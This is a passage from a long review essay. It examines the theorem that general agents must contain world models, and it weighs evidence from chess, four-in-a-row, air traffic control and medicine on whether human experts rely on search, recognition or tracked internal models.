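- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 80%, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

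Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state. Anyone who has these probabilities can simulate the environment.

To see how an outsider can recover them, suppose that turning the handle of a sticky valve opens it 70% of the time, and that the valve closes again after each attempt. The outsider asks the agent to press either a blue or a red button and then turn the handle 100 times. The agent meets its goal if it pressed blue and the valve opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed red and the valve opens more than *k* times. The agent can't influence how often the valve opens, so only its choice of button matters.

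| *k* | Chance of success after pressing blue ("at most *k*") | Chance of success after pressing red ("more than *k*") |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 98% |
| 67 | 29% | 71% |
| 69 | 45% | 55% |
| 70 | 54% | 46% |
| 72 | 70% | 30% |
| 80 | 99% | 1% |

A perfect agent presses red for every *k* up to 69 and blue from 70 onwards. An outsider who knows nothing about the valve can infer from the change at 70 that the valve opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and result gives the whole model.

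The method also works with poor agents. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may press the wrong button as long as that button gives at least half the best possible chance. At *k* = 67, blue gives 29% and red 71%, so the agent must press red. At *k* = 72, it must press blue. Its first switch to blue must therefore come between 68 and 72, so the outsider's estimate will be between 0.68 and 0.72.

Richens and colleagues proved a looser limit on the error that holds for any true probability *p*:

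error ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

A hundred turns of the handle require a goal depth of 201, because each turn adds two steps and pressing the button adds one. With *p* = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.065 for 100 turns and at most 0.032 for 400. The limit falls roughly as 1/√*n*, so the choices of an agent that can pursue longer goals must reveal more about its environment, even if it often fails.

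Rare events can still be missing from the recovered model. If a valve jams once in 1,000 turns, there is a 90% chance that it won't jam in 100 turns. A perfect agent will therefore bet on no jams, and so would an agent that believed jams were impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at a goal depth of 10 to 0.031 at a depth of 200. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn a model and use it to choose their actions. The experiment showed that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, but didn't test whether an agent built without a model would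 acquire one.

### Agents that escape the theorem

Agents that don't look ahead can do well without a model. Richens and colleagues proved that if all of an agent's goals depend on what happens immediately after its first action, its choices reveal nothing about the size of any one probability, even if the agent is perfect. For example, an agent with one attempt to open either of two valves only needs to know which is more reliable, so it will make the same choice whether they open 90% and 10% of the time or 60% and 50%.

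An agent with a single goal can also fall outside the theorem, because the proof compares an agent's choices across many goals. If the outsider asks only about *k* = 50 and the agent presses red, the outsider learns little more than that the valve opens at least half the time. Brooks's can-collecting robot had one goal, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem, although Richens and colleagues present their result as a challenge to his view that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit models.

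The choices of a single-goal agent still carry some information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one goal contains *n* log *m* bits about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions in each. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A full model of the same environment has 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of starting state, action and resulting state. The result doesn't depend on how the agent stores the information.

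### When part of the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for agents that can't see the whole state, as operators and doctors usually can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to these agents, including ones that choose partly at random. The extension requires δ to be below 0.5, because at 0.5 an agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also showed that simpler bets are enough, such as "the valve opens 3 times in a row" against "it fails 10 times in a row". With these bets, the error falls faster, roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

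But an agent can satisfy this version of the theorem without tracking anything. A blindfolded agent can press the right button and then move around the plant at random. There is no time limit, so it will eventually find the valve and turn the handle 100 times. It has to know how reliable the valve is, but it never has to know where it is or whether it has finished. As Cifuentes points out, this works because the goals refer to the real state of the plant. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, and everything looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know anything about the plant.

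*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent has to keep in memory. Suppose a doctor treats patients well whether their blood pressure has fallen from bleeding or from too much anaesthetic. The monitor can show the same reading in both cases, so what the doctor remembers at that moment must differ between them.

Yamin and colleagues calculated how much the doctor's memories in the two groups must differ. Suppose the right treatment is worth at least 10 points more than the wrong one, every patient reaches this reading, and later benefits count in full. If the doctor's average result in each group is within 1 point of the best possible, the doctor can give the wrong treatment to at most 10% of each group. The memories can then overlap by at most 20%.

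The memory could still be as simple as "there was blood in the drain" or "give fluids". Yamin and colleagues also show that an outsider could recover from the memory how each patient would respond to an action. To show this, they had to assume that the memory is good enough to predict the results of many one-step tests, and their result depends heavily on that assumption.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results for agents that perform well on average but may do badly on particular goals. Suppose one bet has a 90% chance of winning and the other 10%. An agent whose success rate is within 5% of the best possible must choose the worse bet less than 6% of the time. If the chances are 55% and 45%, it can choose the worse bet more than a quarter of the time. The agent's memory therefore has to distinguish between histories that call for different bets when one bet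 is clearly better, but it need not when the chances are close.

Nayebi shows that a perfectly recovered model gives the probable results of an action but generally can't establish what would have happened on a particular past occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, an accident investigator would need further assumptions to work out whether closing a valve earlier would have prevented an explosion.

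### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses a model to plan. An agent could store the instruction "press red up to 69 and blue from 70" and follow it without doing any calculation, and an outsider could still recover the 70% figure from its choices. Similarly, a mathematician could use a printed tide table to recover the frequencies built into Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, although the table has no moving parts. Whoever compiled the table needed information about the tides, just as the process that trained or designed the agent needed information about the valve. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not how the agent produces them.

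The proof uses only a small fraction of the possible goals, so an agent could pass every test in the extraction procedure by storing its bets in a table. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the table would need 202,000 entries to cover 101 values of *k* for each of 2,000 probabilities. The agent would also need directions for getting from one state to another, and it might fail at other goals. Broad competence may well require something more compact than a table, because the number of possible goals grows extremely quickly with depth, but proving this would require a limit on the agent's memory, which the theorem doesn't include.

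The procedure can also recover a false belief. If an agent switches from red to blue at 90 when the valve opens 70% of the time, the outsider will learn what the agent seems to believe about the valve. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover an agent's own model, accurate or not, if the agent chooses well by that model's standards. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it.

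### Whether human specialists meet the assumptions

Most human specialists don't meet the assumptions of Richens and colleagues' theorem. An anaesthetist can't see all of a patient's condition, can't reverse a death, and never gets 100 attempts under identical conditions. Refinery equipment wears out, and operators can't undo an explosion. Chess players can see the whole board, but captured pieces don't come back, and a master usually pursues one main goal.

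The operators in Sauer and colleagues' life-support experiment had one main goal, to keep the cabin within set limits, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that those who succeeded had a model. A better test would give them unusual goals, such as emptying one tank by noon while keeping another half full. The more of these goals an operator could achieve, the more information about the system their choices would have to contain.

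To settle whether human experts need internal models, a theorem would have to cover hidden states, irreversible mistakes and imperfect performance, with goals that experts can check for themselves. It would also have to limit memory and thinking time, because without those limits an expert could rely on a huge lookup table or a complete log of the past instead of a model. Wentworth's result limits memory but requires perfect decisions. Nayebi's main results allow imperfect decisions, but they set no memory limit.

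The theorem would also have to show that one internal estimate guides many different decisions, so that changing the estimate would change them all appropriately. For example, a false report of a bigger leak should make Operator B open the reserve valve sooner, order more sealant, and expect a slower rise when the draw stops.

Even this theorem would apply only to experts whose work includes a wide enough range of goals. As Nayebi points out, no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An operator who never has to shut off the draw could do the job perfectly without knowing how fast the tank would fill.

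## Whether stronger players look further ahead: the board-game evidence

The theorems don't settle whether human experts need an internal model, but experiments can help show how much experts use one. Chess suits these experiments because the Elo scale measures skill well. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 76% chance of winning. Anyone who knows the rules also has an internal model of how each move changes the board, and can use it to imagine a move, the opponent's reply and the move after that. Psychologists call this mental simulation "search". They disagree about whether strong players win mainly because they search further or because they recognise more patterns.

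### From de Groot to Kasparov

De Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. His grandmasters, who were among the best in the world, chose better moves than strong amateurs and reached them sooner, but they didn't look reliably further ahead. They seldom examined more than 100 continuations. De Groot concluded that the main difference was in perception. Gobet writes in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that de Groot thought the world champion Max Euwe understood more about a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

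The psychologist Dennis Holding objected in 1985 that de Groot had tested too few people to detect a difference. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) puts de Groot's amateurs about 600 Elo points above the average player, so the comparison could also have missed whatever separates both groups from ordinary players. Holding argued that strong players do search more and are better at judging the positions they imagine.

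*Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* repeated the experiment with a wider range of skill. Gobet gave 48 Swiss players up to 30 minutes to choose a move in one of de Groot's positions. The table shows averages for the 12 players at each level, counting each player's move separately.

| Level (average Elo rating) | Positions considered | Moves looked ahead | Different first moves considered | Minutes before search began |
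|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2317) | 58 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Experts (2101) | 58 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Class A (1903) | 57 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Class B (1699) | 34 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Masters looked about two moves further ahead than class B players, as Holding would expect. But they considered about as many positions as class A players and concentrated on fewer first moves, which fits the recognition view. The longest line, 23 moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player didn't know when to stop because they couldn't judge the positions along the way. Ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and still accounted for 18% after Gobet allowed for differences in search. Something besides search was therefore helping the stronger players, although the experiment didn't measure recognition directly.

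*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examined how well a top player performs with little time to search. Garry Kasparov had played several simultaneous matches against teams of four to eight strong players. His results were only slightly worse than in tournaments, where he had much longer for each move. After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance rating at 2682, about as high as de Groot's grandmasters had reached in their best years. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition plays a much larger part than search at this level. But Kasparov could still have looked several moves ahead in the time he had, so the matches show only that he could play very well without long thought.

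In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to count top grandmasters' blunders. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. Chabris and Hearst took the increase as evidence that search matters more than Simon had claimed. Gobet replied that the players had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time but made only 36% more blunders, which he thought favoured recognition. He also conceded that nobody could say whether the increase was substantial without a prediction of how large it should be.

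Part of the disagreement came from the positions researchers chose. In the position Gobet borrowed from de Groot, a player with enough knowledge never had to look more than nine moves ahead to see that White was winning. When Campitelli and Gobet (2004) set much more complex problems, stronger players searched faster, looked further ahead and considered more positions. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts search extensively when a problem demands it, but can rely on rapid evaluation when time is short. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli later repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but the results broadly supported de Groot.

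### Four in a row

Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to build a model that predicts an individual player's moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

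Their model of a player gives each position a quick score by counting features, such as partly completed rows, and weighting them. It then looks ahead along whichever line of play has the best score so far. Suppose Black has two possible moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first and finds that White's best reply cuts its score to 0.3. The second move now has the higher score, so the model explores it next. The model abandons lines with low scores and leaves out some features at random to imitate lapses of attention.

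The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead the person looked, how often the person overlooked a feature, and how well the person weighted the features.

In games between 40 volunteers, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. It did worse without search. The researchers also tested it on thinking times and eye movements, which they had not used for fitting either. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the actual times at 0.35 on average, which accounts for about an eighth of the variation. In another experiment, the squares the model examined correlated at 0.54 with where ten players looked. A model that predicts both moves and eye movements is better evidence of search than one that predicts only moves, although players might also look at a square because they recognise it as important.

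Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. They gained about 90 Elo points from the first session to the last. The researchers estimated that planning further ahead added 36 points and overlooking fewer features added 46, while slightly worse weighting took away about 7. These figures add up to 75, which leaves about 15 points unexplained, although the standard error of the total is 26. By the last session, the players looked about one move further ahead, even though they were playing faster.

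Van Opheusden and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 randomly chosen users of a phone app who had each played at least 100 games. These users also improved their weighting of the features, probably because they had started with worse weights than the laboratory volunteers.

A further experiment makes the role of planning harder to interpret. Thirty people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. By the model's estimate, they looked about 0.6 of a move further ahead with 20 seconds than with 5. At the rate implied by the learning experiment, this should have improved their play by roughly 20 Elo points, but they played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features on the board when they had more time, and this cancelled out the benefit.

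All these estimates depend on the model. A player who had learned to notice a feature the model lacks might appear to be planning further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues found no sign of this and got similar results from other versions of the model, but they say they can't rule it out. The model also implies that people look four to six moves ahead, which is further than players reported. The researchers explain that the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out, and that the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops sooner gives lower figures but still shows that planning deepens with skill.

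In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that its players searched deeper as they improved, but describe the game as relatively simple. In chess, many useful features are far from obvious, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of such features to account for more of the skill than in their game. The learners in the study were also much less experienced than chess masters, who have usually studied for years.

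### Recognition inside search

To look far ahead, a chess player has to ignore almost all the possible sequences of moves. If every position offers 30 legal moves, there are about 24 million ways to play the next five moves. Considering only three moves in each position reduces that to 243, but the player needs a quick way to choose those three.

Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, argue that recognition suggests moves at every step of the search. The player imagines a move, notices familiar patterns in the imagined position, and thinks of the next move from those. They point out that Chase and Simon had said this in 1973, so Holding was wrong to accuse them of ignoring search. Klein's fire commanders did something similar when they thought of a rescue method and then imagined carrying it out.

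A player who recognises a position can also stop searching there, because they often already have a judgement about who is winning. This may be why the best players sometimes search less than those just below them. In a study by Pertti Saariluoma, masters considered 52 positions on average, while a grandmaster and an international master considered 23.

*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* turned these ideas into a computer program. In a version that approximated a grandmaster, chunks and templates supplied 85% of the moves it considered, and general rules of thumb supplied the rest. These percentages show what the theory implies, but players' mistakes are better evidence. Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, and they usually chose a longer, familiar sequence over a shorter, unfamiliar one. Chassy and Gobet also describe an experiment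 in which players did about 200 Elo points better in positions from openings they specialised in than in those from openings they didn't play. A general ability to look ahead should have helped equally in both kinds of position.

The four-in-a-row results fit this account too. In a memory test, better players were especially good at reconstructing the features that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these features more clearly lets a player judge more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. Some of the 36 points credited to planning may therefore have come from better recognition.

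### Millions of online games

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million online games to examine when players think for longer. For each position, they compared the move a chess program selects when searching one move ahead with the move it selects when searching 15 ahead. They measured the benefit of search as the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves. In ten-minute games, players thought about 6.7 seconds longer when this benefit was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. Stronger players matched their thinking time to the benefit only modestly more closely than weaker players did.

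More time also improves players' moves in positions where search helps. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, examined two positions that thousands of players had reached. In one, search had no benefit, and players with more time chose no better moves. Search had a benefit of about 15 percentage points in the other, where players in slower games chose better moves. Weaker players improved the most, because stronger ones already found good moves in the fastest games. The records can't show whether the stronger players recognised the right idea at once or searched for it very quickly.

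Professional chess players tend to make worse moves when they think for longer. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, studied more than 215,000 moves. In classical games, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move, or 1.8 points after they allowed for the time left and the difficulty of the position. The extra thinking probably didn't cause the errors. Players are likely to move quickly when they recognise the right move and slowly when they don't, and a chess program's measure of difficulty may not capture what a person finds hard.

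Programs that imitate human players also need information about how much time is left. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared two such programs in positions where the human player was very short of time. The program without clock information played better than the humans by about 0.15 pawns per move, while the one with it came within 0.014 pawns of their level. People evidently play better with more time, but search may not account for all of the improvement, since extra time can also help them recognise more patterns.

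In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess. They mention one possible compromise, in which novices become experts through better search and then grandmasters through better recognition.

To separate the two views, researchers would have to improve one ability without the other. They could teach some four-in-a-row learners to spot features in static positions, and have others practise looking ahead from positions with the features already marked. If the first group also began to plan further ahead, and its play improved as much as ordinary learners' did, deeper search would look like a product of recognition. If the second group's play improved just as much while they overlooked features as often as before, search would improve play even without better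 recognition.

### From visible boards to hidden states

A four-in-a-row player can see every piece, so they look ahead from the true position. Operator B has to estimate the leak before forecasting. If the estimate is wrong by 1 litre a minute, B's forecast for ten minutes ahead will be wrong by 10 litres, however carefully B works it out. The board games are therefore good evidence that skilled people use mental simulation, but weak evidence that they track hidden states.

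Even in chess, players can't see their opponent's plan. The four-in-a-row model assumes that the opponent will make the reply with the best score, so it doesn't need to estimate any particular opponent's plan, and it still predicts people's moves fairly well. Van Opheusden and colleagues limit their model to two-player games without chance, and think people may need other methods when a game involves luck or more players.

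Blindfold chess comes closer to tracking, because players are told each move without seeing the board and must update the position in their heads. The grandmasters in Chabris and Hearst's study made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves in blindfold games, not reliably more than the 6.85 they made at a similar speed with the board in view. They may have played more cautiously when they couldn't see the board. They were also told of every change to the position, an advantage that plant operators lack because a joint can start leaking without anyone being told.

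## What experts know when the display is blanked or the case is new

Pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators often have to notice changes for themselves, unlike blindfold chess players, who are told each move. If these experts are tracking the situation, they should still know roughly what is going on when someone hides the display, and they should also cope with unfamiliar cases. Researchers have tested experts with hidden displays mostly in aviation and with unfamiliar cases mostly in medicine.

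### Freezing the simulation

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley called these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. At the leaking tank, Operator B perceives that the gauge reads 104 litres, comprehends that the tank is losing 1 litre a minute because of a 3-litre leak, and projects that the level will reach 100 litres in four minutes.

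Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), takes place in a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks the participant what is happening. The experimenter then checks the answers against what was actually happening and restarts the simulation.

The psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues developed a rival test, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the displays on and times the answers. A controller doesn't have to memorise an aircraft's call sign if they know where to find it on the radar screen. This is close to Rodney Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. A controller who has already noticed that two aircraft are going to conflict should answer a question about them faster than one who has to work it out on the spot.

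*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 measurement tools by examining 14 earlier reviews, and found the most evidence for SAGAT. With SPAM, operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so their answers may partly reflect their workload. SPAM made performance worse or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies. None of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT, although some reviewers consider the freezes disruptive. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but their ratings usually have little relation to their scores on either test.

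### Twelve air traffic controllers

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried both tests on 12 instructors with an average of 19 years in air traffic control. The instructors handled simulated traffic for half an hour at a time. In one session the researchers froze the simulation to ask six questions, and in another they asked six by telephone with the radar still on. Half of the questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and half were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way.

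After each session, an expert counted the actions the controller would still have to take to get every aircraft safely out of the sector. A lower count meant that the controller had moved traffic more efficiently. In the frozen sessions, controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly had less work left, but those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more work left. These two scores and a rating of effort together accounted for 74% of the variation in unfinished work. Four controllers did well only on questions about the present and had an average of 24 actions left, while two did well only on questions about the future and had an average of 8. In the telephone sessions, slower answers about the future also went with more unfinished work, but only weakly.

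Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers concentrate on the present and neglect the future. In an earlier chess study by Durso's group, questions about the current position separated novices from better players, but only questions about the future separated masters from intermediate players.

The controller study is too small to be strong evidence. Each question had two possible answers, so someone who guessed would get at least two out of three right half the time, and luck could have put several controllers in the wrong group. Attention to the present also had benefits. Controllers who answered more questions about the present correctly in the telephone session got better overall ratings from the expert. Those who did so in the frozen session had caught more of the mistakes, such as a wrong computer entry, that the researchers planted in a separate session. The expert's ratings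 had little relation to the amount of unfinished work, another measure of performance.

A study of pilots provides some support. In *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing*, Strybel, Vu and colleagues used both tests during simulated approaches to a large airport, where pilots had to manage their own distance from other aircraft. Accuracy in SAGAT sessions and response time in SPAM sessions each predicted how much the pilots' airspeed varied.

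But prediction doesn't always require an estimate of a hidden state. Radar shows where aircraft are and how fast they are moving, so a controller can often predict a conflict by extending their paths. Operator A could likewise predict that a falling gauge will keep falling without suspecting a leak.

### What controllers remember

Two experiments tested what air traffic controllers remember when they can't see the radar. Gronlund, Dougherty and colleagues (1997), in *The Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control*, paused a simulation about every ten minutes and asked controllers to mark every aircraft on a blank map, then answer questions about particular aircraft. Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues (1998), in *Aircraft Importance and Its Relevance to Situation Awareness*, used a similar method to test whether controllers remember more about aircraft that might conflict.

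| | 1997 experiment (18 controllers) | 1998 experiment (11 controllers) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft placed on the map | 90% | 80% |
| Average error in position | 5 nautical miles | 9.6 nautical miles |
| Altitude recalled correctly | 71% | 57% |
| Other details recalled correctly | 42% (several kinds) | 21% (ground speed) |

The controllers didn't seem to remember aircraft in chunks, the way chess masters remember pieces. In the 1997 experiment, they marked aircraft at a steady pace without the quick bursts that chunks should produce, and more than 60% of the aircraft did not belong to any group the controllers could name. Gronlund and colleagues think the controllers used their knowledge of the airspace to work through the map. However, the controllers also had to write a label beside each mark, which may have hidden some bursts.

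Some aircraft changed altitude three times before the pause. Controllers gave the wrong altitude for about a third of these, but only one wrong answer matched an earlier altitude of the same aircraft. This is what we would expect if controllers were tracking altitude, since someone who keeps an estimate up to date doesn't need the old value.

In the 1998 experiment, controllers remembered the positions of all aircraft about equally well. They remembered altitudes better for level aircraft that might conflict with another aircraft than for aircraft that never would. Gronlund and colleagues suggest that controllers use position to decide which aircraft matter, then concentrate on those aircraft's altitudes. Controllers remembered speeds poorly, but this may be less of a problem than it looks. Although the experiment didn't test this, a controller could remember that two aircraft will meet in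 three minutes without remembering how fast either is flying.

The results for climbing aircraft are harder to reconcile with tracking. When one aircraft was climbing through the altitude of another, controllers knew the level aircraft's altitude 72% of the time and the climbing aircraft's only 18% of the time. Some controllers may have given the climbing aircraft's current height instead of its assigned altitude, which the question asked for, but counting roughly correct current heights as right raised the score only to 30%. The controllers also didn't realise how little they knew. When asked for a range that they were 95% sure contained the right altitude, they gave a narrower one for climbing aircraft (about 1,300 feet) than for level ones (about 3,300 feet).

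A controller who is tracking the traffic ought to pay particular attention to whatever is changing. This also matters for safety, because in 1993 aircraft changing altitude were involved in 83% of the cases in which American controllers at high-altitude centres let aircraft get too close together. The experiment used only a few such pairs of aircraft, and Gronlund and colleagues say the result may not apply more widely.

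### How closely awareness goes with performance

Endsley's meta-analysis, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021, strongly favoured SAGAT over SPAM. In 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, it detected 94% of the differences in awareness that researchers had expected, for example between novices and experts. SPAM detected 64%. The average correlation with performance was 0.46 for SAGAT scores and 0.41 for SPAM scores.

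Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that these averages included only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Half of the studies they re-examined had 24 participants or fewer. With 24 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.27 to count as nearly significant, so the method would leave out a weaker correlation even if it was real. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in detail in 38 of the papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving figures, or tested a link and never reported it.

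Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) then searched the literature more systematically and combined 678 correlations from 77 papers. The average was 0.26, and they estimated that individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the link between situation awareness and performance as moderate and positive.

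A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of the operators in the top half for awareness are also in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With Endsley's correlation of 0.46, the share would be about 65%. An employer could not pick out the best operators by their test scores in either case.

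This counts against the idea that tracking accounts for most of expertise, but the tests may underestimate the link. A score on a few questions depends partly on luck, and random error in either measure lowers the observed correlation. For example, if random error made up 50% of the variation in awareness scores and 30% of the variation in performance scores, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.26.

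Many studies may also have asked about the wrong things. Endsley left out weak results on the grounds that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. Durso and colleagues' study supports this, because knowledge of the present and knowledge of the future had opposite relationships with unfinished work, and a combined score could have hidden both. But counting results as relevant only if they are statistically significant guarantees a favourable answer. Researchers need to say before the experiment which knowledge should help with which task.

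Measuring awareness without interrupting the operator would also help. Shen (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, used brain activity, eye movements and other signals from 31 people to predict whether they would score high or low on questions during a freeze. The predictions worked for perception and comprehension, but for projection they were not significantly better than giving the same answer every time.

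### Students who learn causes

Hiding the display tests whether experts keep an estimate up to date, while an unfamiliar case tests whether they understand how the situation works. Medicine is convenient for the second test because teachers can explain the same disease in different ways. Nicole Woods, Lee Brooks and Geoffrey Norman compared students who learned the causes of symptoms with students who learned only which symptoms go with which disease.

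One student might memorise that patients with an underactive thyroid gain weight, feel cold and have a slow pulse. Another might learn that thyroid hormones set the pace at which the body uses energy, so a shortage slows many processes. The second student can use this explanation to work out a symptom they have forgotten.

*The value of basic science in clinical diagnosis* (Woods, Brooks and Norman, 2005) reported that the two groups diagnosed written cases about equally well straight after learning, but that the students who had learned causes were more accurate after a delay. *The role of biomedical knowledge in diagnosis of difficult clinical cases* (2007), by the same researchers, again found an advantage for students who had learned causes, this time on harder cases.

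The immediate tie matters because a test on the day of the lesson would have made the explanations look useless. In Sauer and colleagues' life-support experiment, too, part of the benefit of system training was how well it lasted.

These experiments are good evidence that learning the causes of symptoms helps beginners, because the researchers decided what each group would learn. They are weaker evidence about how the students reached a diagnosis. A student might have mentally simulated the disease to see which symptoms it would produce, or the explanation might just have made the list of symptoms easier to remember. The students were also not experts, and a doctor who has seen hundreds of patients with thyroid disease may no longer need the explanation.

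### Compressed knowledge

The Dutch psychologists Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen proposed that doctors keep their causal knowledge but compress it, a process they called encapsulation. Suppose a patient who injects drugs has a fever and shaking chills. A medical student may reason that a dirty needle carried bacteria into the blood and that the immune response raised the patient's temperature. An experienced doctor thinks "sepsis", a single concept that covers the whole chain. According to Schmidt and Boshuizen, the doctor can still reason through the separate steps when a case is difficult.

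Encapsulation combines recognition with an internal model. In routine cases, a doctor uses a compressed concept much as Operator A uses the "bad joint" pattern, but the doctor can also recover the reasons behind the concept. If the theory is right, people who watch experts handle routine cases will underestimate the importance of the experts' causal knowledge.

In *On the role of biomedical knowledge in clinical reasoning by experts, intermediates and novices* (1992), Boshuizen and Schmidt asked people at different stages of medical training to think aloud about a case. The experienced doctors mentioned biomedical causes less often than advanced students did, but gave detailed causal explanations when asked afterwards. The theory also fits memory studies, in which advanced students often recall more details of a case than beginners or experienced doctors, possibly because the doctors remember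 a few concepts that summarise the details.

A doctor who can explain a diagnosis afterwards may not have used the explanation to reach it. Vimla Patel, Guy Groen and colleagues argued that clinical and biomedical knowledge are largely separate, and that doctors mainly classify patients by their signs and use biomedical science to make sense of the findings. Studies of skin disease also support the view that doctors diagnose by recognition. Lee Brooks, Norman and Scott Allen found in 1991 that doctors diagnosed a skin condition more accurately if they had recently seen a similar-looking example of it. General causal knowledge can't easily explain this, because one more example adds almost nothing to what a doctor knows about causes.

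Some evidence suggests that doctors unpack their knowledge when a case is hard. In a 1994 study by Norman and colleagues, kidney specialists drew on physiology when they worked on difficult problems. But kidney medicine may be unusual, because its specialists often have to work out how salt, water and acid levels affect one another, while skin specialists have less need for this kind of reasoning. Doctors who talk about causes in a difficult case may also be searching for a diagnosis without success, so researchers need to show that the reasoning made them more accurate.

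### An experiment that could separate the views

An experiment could combine the two tests by putting experienced anaesthetists in a simulator. Each simulated patient's blood pressure would fall, either from internal bleeding or from too much anaesthetic. Researchers could vary how familiar the case looks independently of its cause. Some bleeding patients would show the usual signs, while others would be taking a drug that suppresses the fast pulse that normally accompanies bleeding. All the anaesthetists would know what the drug does, but none would have met this combination before.

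The researchers would freeze the simulation, hide the monitor and ask the anaesthetist how much blood the patient had lost and how reducing the anaesthetic would affect the patient's blood pressure. They would decide in advance which treatment each answer should affect. They would also give some anaesthetists a false report of the blood loss, to see whether the anaesthetists' predictions and treatment changed together.

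If anaesthetists rely on recognition, they should do much worse when the usual signs are missing. If they weigh cues, a formula fitted to their decisions in ordinary cases should still predict their decisions in unusual ones, including their mistakes. If they track an internal model, they should allow for the drug, estimate the blood loss fairly well and change their treatment when they receive the false report. Schmidt and Boshuizen's theory also predicts that a second task that occupies working memory, such as adding numbers, should do little harm in familiar cases but considerable harm in unfamiliar ones, where the anaesthetist has to work through the causes.

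## Whether experts can report what they track

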